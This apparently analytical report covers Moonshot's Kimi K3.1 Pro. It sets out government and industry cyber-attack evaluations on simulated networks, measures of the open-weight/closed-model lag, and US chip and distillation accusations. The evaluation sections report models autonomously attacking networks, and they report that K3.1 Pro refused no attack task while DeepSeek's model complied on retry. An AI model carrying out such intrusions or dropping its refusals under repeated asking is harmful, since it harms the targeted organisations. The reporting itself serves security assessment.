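| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best models) |

K3 never gained full control, so its score of 32.2 per cent came entirely from partial progress. Zero successes in 41 tasks would be fairly likely if the true rate were a few per cent, but not if it were near the American models' 49 per cent. However, all 41 flaws are in one well-protected program, so the result may not apply to other software. On Moonshot's own exploit test, which covers a range of programs and gives the model a hint, K3 solved a third of the tasks.

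One complete attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. The average step reached is better evidence because it also counts progress in failed attempts. K3 is about a third of the way from GLM-5.2 to the leading American models on that measure.

CAISI also placed the models on a combined scale of hacking ability, where each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks would solve 91 per cent with another 400 points. K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

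The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the July figures overstate how much more an American model would have helped an ordinary customer than K3 would have.

CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if directed to and given network access. Irregular, a testing firm that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the firm had previously tested. On a set of challenges that GLM-5.2 had failed entirely, K3 kept track of what it had learned and recovered from failed approaches. On a harder set, FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

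### The December evaluation of K3.1 Pro

AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December. It found that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

AISI treats Mythos 5 as representative of the best closed models of June, though Anthropic had a more capable model by December. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models, Mythos 5 scored modestly higher on security benchmarks than its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

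AISI reported earlier in the year that an updated version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an older range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. If K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos 5, it should complete The Last Ones much more often than K3 did. This is an inference from different ranges, and running K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones would be a simple way to check it.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* said that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro has now made a similar jump, at least on these ranges.

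With few attempts, two models can look "comparable" even if their true success rates differ widely. AISI's July procedure allowed ten attempts per range, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. If two models each completed a range five times under that procedure, their true success rates could still differ by about 40 percentage points. Pooling 30 attempts over three ranges would reduce that margin to about 25 points. Counting the steps completed narrows it further, but the tests would still not detect small differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

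Three ranges are also a small sample of the networks an attacker might meet. In July, AISI gave its range results less weight than its results on 70 shorter tasks for the same reason. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it had made no special effort to get their best performance. Someone who wrote better agent software for K3.1 Pro, or trained it further, might get more from it than AISI did. A model that ran out of tokens on a range might also have completed it with a higher limit.

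The range that neither model completed is probably Zero Energy, which AISI had described a week earlier as its hardest to date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models completed it in every finished run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

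If the unfinished range was Zero Energy, K3.1 Pro is much further behind OpenAI in hacking than its general scores at launch suggested. In that case, the revised Intelligence Index, which put it 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra, was a better indication of the gap.

### No refusals

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task in AISI's evaluation. In July, K3's safeguards had also failed to stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a similar problem. It refused some of AISI's shorter security tasks, but usually complied when the testers tried again.

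K3.1 Pro's lack of refusals means that its scores were not lowered by refusals of tasks it could have done. It also means that someone with the weights may not need to remove a safeguard before using the model for an attack. The main protection in the weights themselves was therefore Moonshot's removal of security material from the training data, and AISI obtained its results with that protection in place.

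### Artificial Analysis's security tests

Artificial Analysis also found a large improvement over K3. The score on its Cyber Index, which combines several security tests, rose from 41 to 64 per cent, Franzen reports. On one test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, the score rose from 58 to 95 per cent.

CyberGym-E2E is based on 920 real flaws in 139 open-source projects. It tests whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate that it exists and write a patch, whereas AISI's ranges measure only attacks. A high score on CyberGym-E2E is therefore partly good news for defenders, who need a model that can do all three on their own code.

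K3.1 Pro's success rate on CyberGym rose from 58 to 95 per cent, which leaves later models little room to show improvement. Daybreak Blue scored 93 per cent, but a two-point difference so close to the maximum is a poor basis for ranking the two models. Many security tests become less useful in this way. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now need only months to master evaluations meant to last for years.

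K3.1 Pro still has more room to improve on the Cyber Index than on CyberGym. If CyberGym is one of the index's components, the model must average less than 64 per cent on the rest, so its 95 per cent on CyberGym overstates its security skills as a whole.

K3.1 Pro also scored seven points higher on the index than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 57 per cent, whereas DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in Moonshot's exploit test. That lead on the index, together with AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, makes it less likely that attackers could already get the same help from DeepSeek's cheaper model.

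### What the results say about the data removal

All these tests used the released version of K3.1 Pro, from which Moonshot had removed the security material. They show that the model still had a great deal of hacking ability, but they cannot show how much the removal reduced it. The only direct measurement of that is Moonshot's own comparison, in which the model scored 90.5 per cent with the material and 81.0 per cent without it.

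Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 does not isolate the effect of the removal, because the 23-point rise on the Cyber Index also reflects everything else Moonshot changed. The published scores would be the same whether the other changes added 25 points and the removal took away two, or the other changes added 40 and the removal took away 17.

If the removal had seriously damaged the model's security skills, they would probably have improved less since July than its other skills. The two tests with the largest gains don't show this pattern. K3.1 Pro fails about an eighth as often as K3 on CyberGym, a security test, and a little over a third as often on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test. This is weak evidence that the removal had little effect, because the tests differ in difficulty and K3 had unusual trouble with Terminal-Bench.

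K3.1 Pro did not complete one cyber range that GPT-6 Astra probably did. The hardest attacks may need specialist knowledge that Moonshot removed from the model's training, but a general weakness in the most difficult terminal work could also explain the failure. That weakness would account for K3.1 Pro trailing Astra by 30 points on Terminal-Bench-Science as well, even though nobody removed scientific material from its training.

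AISI noted in July that when a model stalls on a range, it is not possible to tell from its progress whether it lacked security knowledge or lost track of a long task. K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is equally hard to interpret, because it also runs commands much more reliably.

### How simulated networks differ from defended ones

Attacking a cyber range differs from attacking a real company. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that the attack could be completed. The model starts inside the network, although getting in is often a large part of a real attacker's work.

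The lack of alarms probably matters most in a long attack. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, an attacker who carried out every step perfectly would reach the end only 19 per cent of the time. If the chance were 2 per cent, the attacker would reach the end 52 per cent of the time. A model that tries many things before it finds one that works would do worse, because each failed action gives defenders another chance to notice.

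Failed attempts on a range also cost little. The 100 million tokens in a run would cost $37 at K3.1 Pro's API prices if 95 per cent were cached input, 4 per cent new input and 1 per cent output. Ten attempts would cost $370, so even a model that succeeds one time in ten could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. On a real network, however, the first failed attempt may lead the owner to close the hole the attacker needs for the next nine.

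AISI's newer ranges are more realistic. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the two OpenAI models had to find weaknesses that its designers had not intended. But no security team was watching it, and Thesis9 reports that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on ranges with stronger security, which is therefore better evidence of a practical threat than K3's single success on The Last Ones, but it doesn't show how either model would perform against defenders who respond.

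Despite these limits, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said after the Zero Energy results that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The lack of defenders also makes the ranges less realistic for some targets than for others. A large bank has staff who investigate alarms around the clock, so AISI's results probably overstate what K3.1 Pro could do there. Many small firms, schools and local clinics have no such staff, so the ranges may be fairly realistic for them once an attacker is inside the network.

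## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Analysts measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in two ways. A points gap is the difference between their best scores on the same test. A lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 14 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and its lag on the same firm's Progress Index was 64 days.

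The points gap also depends on how fast closed models improve, so it can change while the lag stays the same. If closed models gain 5 points a month on some test, an open model three months behind will trail by 15 points. If they start gaining 10 points a month, the same lag will leave it 30 points behind. If every developer stopped releasing models, the lag would grow by a day each day while the points gap stayed fixed.

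### Points behind on the Intelligence Index

According to 凤凰网, Artificial Analysis said when K3.1 Pro launched that publishing its weights would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and K3.1 Pro scored 55. The earlier 12-point gap implies that some open-weight model had already scored about 46 on that version of the index, slightly more than Kimi K3's 44.

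The gap stayed at 3 points for four days. It returned to 12 points on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

The table shows how the gap has changed since April. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3 three points behind Claude Fable 5. In the July row and both October rows, the open model's weights were promised but not yet public.

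| Date (2026) | Index version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Early version 4 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 July | Early version 4 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
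| 4 November | 5.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 14 |
| 23 November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 19 |

The change of tests caused the entire rise from 3 to 12, and new closed models caused the entire rise from 12 to 19, so the column does not show a single trend.

Four tests account for about 11 points of the 12-point gap, after weighting each test as the index does. K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on the physics test CritPt. It trails by at least 18 on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, where Artificial Analysis found no open-weight model above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 28 per cent, against 46 for Opus. But K3.1 Pro led every closed model in the same comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a single test could show anything from a small lead to a 31-point deficit.

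Version 5 also makes the release of the weights look more important. By its scores of 27 October, publishing them would raise the best score among downloadable models by 14 points, from 32 to 46, whereas the launch claim implied a gain of 9. Until 4 November, no downloadable model scored as high as Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, which had 36. Moonshot trailed the leader by 14 points, and other open-weight developers trailed by about twice as much.

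Customers who only want an API may care more about how K3.1 Pro compares with closed models at the same price than about how far it trails the leader. GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same token prices, scored three points below K3.1 Pro on the old version and scores nine points above it on the new one.

### The Progress Index

The Intelligence Index is unsuitable for measuring the lag because its versions differ, and a closed model from 2024 and an open one from 2026 may have no version in common. Artificial Analysis released the Progress Index with version 5 to solve this problem, and describes it as a single, consistent scale for comparing models released years apart.

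The scale uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains a similar index, notes that the method allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In its usual form, it predicts a model's score on a test from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once.

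This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as a third model has taken a test in common with each. For example, if a is 1 and an old test has a difficulty of 0, a 2024 model that scores 50 per cent on it has a capability of 0. A 2025 model that scores 88 per cent on the old test has a capability of 2. If it scores 50 per cent on a new test, that test also has a difficulty of 2. A 2026 model that takes only the new test and scores 88 per cent then has a capability of 4.

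*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) argues for this approach. Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so tracking a long trend means combining many of them. The method doesn't assume how quickly models improve.

The units of such a scale are arbitrary. The blogger datamager built one from old Artificial Analysis leaderboards and set the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 at 1,200. On that scale, the older GPT-4 Turbo scores 530. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, which is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores on the same index.

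Measuring capability with a single number also means assuming that models which are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others. K3.1 Pro fits this assumption poorly, since it leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but is far behind on scientific work in a terminal. Its score of 337 averages strengths and weaknesses that a user would want to know separately. The index also doesn't account for cost, because Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model at its highest-scoring reasoning setting.

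### Raschka's calculation

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to calculate lags for several major open-weight releases. The lag at release is the number of days from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Twelve of those days are due to Moonshot's decision to sell API access before releasing the weights. Customers who needed only the API could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1.

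By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag runs from 1 September to the current date, so it grows by one day every day and reaches 100 days on 10 December if K3.1 Pro is still the best open-weight model. If someone published the weights of a higher-scoring model, analysts would instead measure from the day a closed model first reached that higher score.

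The lag can drop suddenly when a new open-weight model takes the lead. Kimi K3's lag was 95 days when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July and had grown to 194 days by 3 November. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days on 4 November. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash may have shortened the open-weight lag somewhat in October, so the drop for open models as a group was probably smaller. A fair comparison of K3 and K3.1 Pro uses either their lags at release or their lags on the same date.

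EconoTimes missed this distinction when it wrote that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. K3.1 Pro took 64 days by Raschka's definition, and the other 29 days came after its weights were released.

K3.1 Pro's lag measures how old its level of ability is, not how much better the newest closed models are, so new closed models don't affect it. Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on 3 December, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but the lag would have been 93 days even if Fable 5.2 had scored 500 or never come out.

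Raschka's figures suggest that closed models have recently improved faster. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 by 9 June and Fable 5.1 had reached 337 by 1 September, a gain of roughly 14 points in 84 days. Closed models gained another 31 points in the next 93 days. If that pace continues, an open-weight model that arrives 64 days late will trail by about twice as many points as it would have in the summer.

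### How exact the 64 days are

A lag in days looks more precise than the scores used to calculate it. The best closed-model score rises only when a new model is released, so a small change in an open model's score can move the date when closed models reached that score by weeks. If K3.1 Pro had scored 14 points lower, it would have matched Fable 5 instead of Fable 5.1, and its lag at release would have been 148 days. Each of those 14 points adds six days to the lag on average, so an error of five points in K3.1 Pro's score could mean an error of a month in its lag.

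The lag also depends on which version of the Intelligence Index is used. On version 4.3.2, K3.1 Pro scored two points higher than Fable 5.1, so a different closed model must have been the first to match it. If that was Opus 5.5, which came out later in September, the lag was between 35 and 63 days. On version 5, Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than K3.1 Pro, so the lag was at least 64 days. It could have been much longer if an earlier closed model had already reached K3.1 Pro's score of 46.

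### Earlier open-weight releases

The lag at release has not narrowed steadily since 2024. The table gives Raschka's figures for five releases, with the last column counted back from the day the weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release (days) | Closed models had reached its score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 12 September 2024 |
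| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 | 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 | 1 September 2026 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 | 9 June 2026 |

In the first three rows, the dates in the last column appear to correspond to OpenAI model releases. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, and o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model, came out on 12 September 2024. The April date is probably for GPT-5.5.

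K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the five models, but it is only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's. Moonshot cut its own lag by a month between July and November, but two releases from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the newest model in the table, Ergo, has the longest lag at 175 days. Ergo was not the best open-weight model when it came out, so its figure measures the lag of the leading American open-weight model, not open-weight models in general.

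DeepSeek-R1 came 130 days after o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained in a new way to reason at length before answering. Other developers had to work out how to do the same. With Llama 3.1, Meta only had to match a better model of a familiar kind. A lag measured soon after a new training method appears may therefore be longer, even if open-weight developers have become no slower.

### Estimates from security tests and task length

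Britain's AI Security Institute found a longer lag in hacking. In July it estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For each open-weight model, the institute looked for a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates.

The two ends of the July range come from two tests of GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which put it about four months behind. On The Last Ones, a simulated network that requires a long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

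The difference was even larger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It matched a closed model from five months earlier on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that network must therefore have been more than seven months, so the institute's range somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag. The range is also based on only two open-weight models, so the improvement since 2025 is fairly uncertain.

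In December AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable at hacking to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held. June to 4 November is between four and five months, at least twice the 64-day lag on the Progress Index. The difference may be because hacking is one of K3.1 Pro's weaker fields, especially since Moonshot removed security material from its training. AISI's comparison may also overstate the lag, because K3.1 Pro might match some closed models from July or August too. Only testing those models on the same networks would show whether it does.

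Even with a steady lag, attackers can download much more capable models than before. In July, the best open-weight model matched the level that closed models had reached in the winter. By November, open-weight models had matched the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in the spring.

The institute also found that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An open-weight model may thus arrive months late but offer the same ability for less than half the price. For an attacker who needs many attempts, the lower price could matter as much as the delay.

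Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated in September that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. If that length doubled every four months for closed models, a 4.4-month lag would mean that open-weight models could handle tasks a little under half as long. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of four months.

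Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But its estimate of 4.4 months is longer than Raschka's figures for either Kimi release, so there is little sign that Mozilla chose a method that favours open models. The estimates are also closer than they seem, because by 1 September, when Mozilla's data ended, Kimi K3's lag on the Progress Index had grown from 95 days to 131, or 4.3 months. Part of the agreement may be luck, because Mozilla fitted trends to many models while Raschka dated individual ones.

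### The argument that benchmarks belong to an era

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is a mistake to measure the gap with the same tests over many years. They say people design each benchmark to distinguish between the models available at the time. Developers then improve their models on it until the scores are all close to the maximum, and everyone moves to a harder test.

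An old test can therefore make the gap look too small. If a closed model scores 98 per cent and an open one 96, they look almost equal, even if the closed model has gained abilities that the test doesn't measure. A new test can make the gap look too large if its designers choose tasks that only the newest closed models can do. The Intelligence Index has had both problems. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had mastered, and the harder tests added in October quadrupled the measured gap.

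Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, then reasoning, and now agents. For the early era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests covering school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming tasks. Those tests would be useless for comparing K3.1 Pro with Opus 5.5. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release.

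Researchers found that the gap between open-weight and closed models moves in cycles. A leading company discovers a better way to train models and jumps ahead, then competitors work out the method and catch up. In each era, open-weight models matched the era's first closed model in about half the time it took in the previous era.

This could be consistent with Raschka's figures, which show no steady narrowing, because the two calculations measure different things. SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match the closed model that opened an era. By then, the closed companies may have released several better ones. When an open model reaches a level of ability, Raschka measures how long ago the first closed model reached it. Open developers could copy each breakthrough faster and still remain two to four months behind the latest closed models.

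The halving is also based on only three eras. These give two comparisons, which are weak evidence that the catch-up time will halve again. The result depends as well on the researchers' judgment of when each era began and which tests represent it. They acknowledge that choosing the best model at a given time is subjective, and they tested both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 where experts disagreed.

Their warning about old tests is more convincing, and it also applies to the Progress Index. The index adjusts for how difficult each test is, but it misses any ability that none of its tests measured at the time. SemiAnalysis points out that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. R1's 130-day lag on tests may therefore understate how far behind it was in practice. If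 so, open-weight models have caught up more since 2025 than the lags suggest.

### Unreleased closed models

All these estimates count only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally 60 days before its release, K3.1 Pro would have been 124 days behind at publication instead of 64.

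Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. It was selling access 12 days earlier, and must have finished training before that. A comparison of what the companies could do internally would have to subtract this time from the 124 days. Closed companies probably keep their models private for longer, because a company at the frontier can wait, while Moonshot has a strong reason to release a model before competitors make it outdated. Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot publishes the dates needed to confirm this.

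For someone choosing a model, the public lag is the one that matters, because private models aren't for sale. It is less clear which lag matters for security. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a private model adds to that time only if its developer lets defenders use it before release.

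## American reaction: chips, distillation and competition

Kimi K3 led several senior American officials to accuse Moonshot of theft in July. The response to K3.1 Pro in October was much quieter and came mostly from analysts and testing firms, who discussed how good it was. The most consequential American step since then is a chip rule that took effect on 19 November and could delay Moonshot's next models.

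### Responses to K3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis and Franzen assessed the model favourably on launch day, 23 October, and Lambert was more reserved two days later. No senior American official appears to have singled it out. On launch day, Constantin described Moonshot as under pressure from Washington, but cited the July accusation against K3 as the example.

K3 had arrived months before analysts expected a Chinese model of its class, so K3.1 Pro was less of a surprise. American companies had also moved ahead since K3. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘宗明, 2026), a Chinese commentary published three days after the launch, lists the releases of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Chinese developers released only smaller "Flash" models in those months. Diplomacy may also have influenced the American reaction, since President Trump expected to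 meet Xi Jinping in November for the third time that year.

Investors' response to K3.1 Pro is hard to separate from their general worry about open models. In August, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described the worry that if open models stay close to the best closed ones at a fraction of the cost, customers may treat models as interchangeable, which would reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profit margins. By then Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless think the outlook for closed companies is better than investors fear.

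### The White House accusation of July 2026

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on its outputs. He claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this, which switched quickly between ways of reaching American models "to avoid detection" (Quartz, 2026).

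The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW reported. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

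Kratsios offered little evidence outsiders could check. His post begins "We have information that", but he didn't publish the information. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers objected to the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. The government may have good intelligence that it can't reveal without exposing its source. But readers can't tell whether it does, so the post alone is poor evidence for his claim.

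Moonshot did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. China's Ministry of Commerce later said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

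佘宗明 reports that a Moonshot representative said K3's improvement came mainly from its original architecture and not from copying existing models. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained on some of Claude's outputs. The reported reply does not address the chips.

Schwartz reported in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, was already investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Neither sanctions nor an Entity List designation appears to have followed by early December.

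### Buying chips and renting them

Kratsios accused Moonshot both of acquiring GB300 servers and of accessing GB300s in Thailand, a distinction that matters legally. A Chinese company can't avoid the export rules by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law (2026), the international trade blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring.

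The legality of renting chips was less clear. If a Thai company owned the servers and Moonshot only sent work to them over the internet, nobody had exported a chip to a Chinese firm. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that physical export controls did not reach such arrangements, and the House passed his bill to cover them. In its November rule, BIS made several statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers these statements significant "but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

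Kratsios's claim about the chips could therefore be accurate whether or not Moonshot broke the law. Purchase records or a data centre's customer records would settle much of this. They would also show whether Moonshot used the chips to train K3, which Kratsios said was only likely, or to answer customers' requests.

### Distillation as an accusation

A developer can distil a closed model without seeing its weights. It sends the model a large number of tasks, stores the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar text. For agent tasks, the stored material can include each command the closed model gives and how it responds to the result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American complaint is that Chinese companies used false accounts to distil the models of competitors that forbid it.

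Anthropic made the most specific public case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of these, concentrated on coding, tool use, agents, data analysis and computer vision, according to TechInformed. Anthropic linked the traffic to Moonshot partly because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is much better evidence than a general resemblance between two models, though only Anthropic has the records.

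The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA widened the accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory covering DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. According to MeriTalk, the agencies counted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

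Their boldest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The volume of data doesn't establish this. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, so distillation on this scale can't have supplied most of a model's knowledge. It could still have mattered a great deal in post-training, where a much smaller number of good solutions to hard tasks can train a model to do similar work. Testing the claim would require knowing how much worse K3 would be without the copied material.

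Moonshot had little time to distil Fable in particular. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. For part of that time, the American government had export controls on Fable. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, but K3's pretraining must have been nearly or completely finished before Fable went on sale. China's commerce ministry cites this short interval to reject the accusation altogether. That goes too far, because Moonshot could also have drawn on older Claude models.

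Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a single distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. If the operator was Moonshot, the case supports Kratsios. OpenAI also told American lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was copying its models. 佘宗明 writes that OpenAI published its first report on countering distillation in the two months before K3.1 Pro.

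The ministry has a point about the double standard as far as the technique itself is concerned. It says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and Gordon reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid the use Anthropic complained of. The White House makes roughly the same distinction. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objected to covert, large-scale distillation.

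### Whether K3.1 Pro refutes the charge

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation over the summer and autumn, and for about two months no Chinese developer released a new flagship. Some people took the gap as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘宗明 argues that K3.1 Pro is the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model even with the defences in place.

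The argument holds only if the defences worked against Moonshot in particular. According to Kratsios, the company had a platform designed to get round such obstacles, so stricter checks may have reduced its requests without stopping them. Anthropic could publish how many suspected requests it blocked before and after the change, but that count would not include the requests it failed to notice.

It also depends on Moonshot having trained without material it already had. Answers collected in the spring remain useful in the autumn, and stricter checks on new accounts can't remove answers a company has already stored. Moonshot could realistically have used such answers, since the agencies' advisory appeared only 45 days before K3.1 Pro and the company must have begun preparing its training tasks well before the launch.

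The architectural defence is also weaker for K3.1 Pro than it was for K3. 佘宗明 lists four innovations, including Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and is right that nobody could get them by copying a chatbot's answers. But K3 already had them in July, and nearly everything Moonshot added in October was post-training, the stage where another model's answers would help most.

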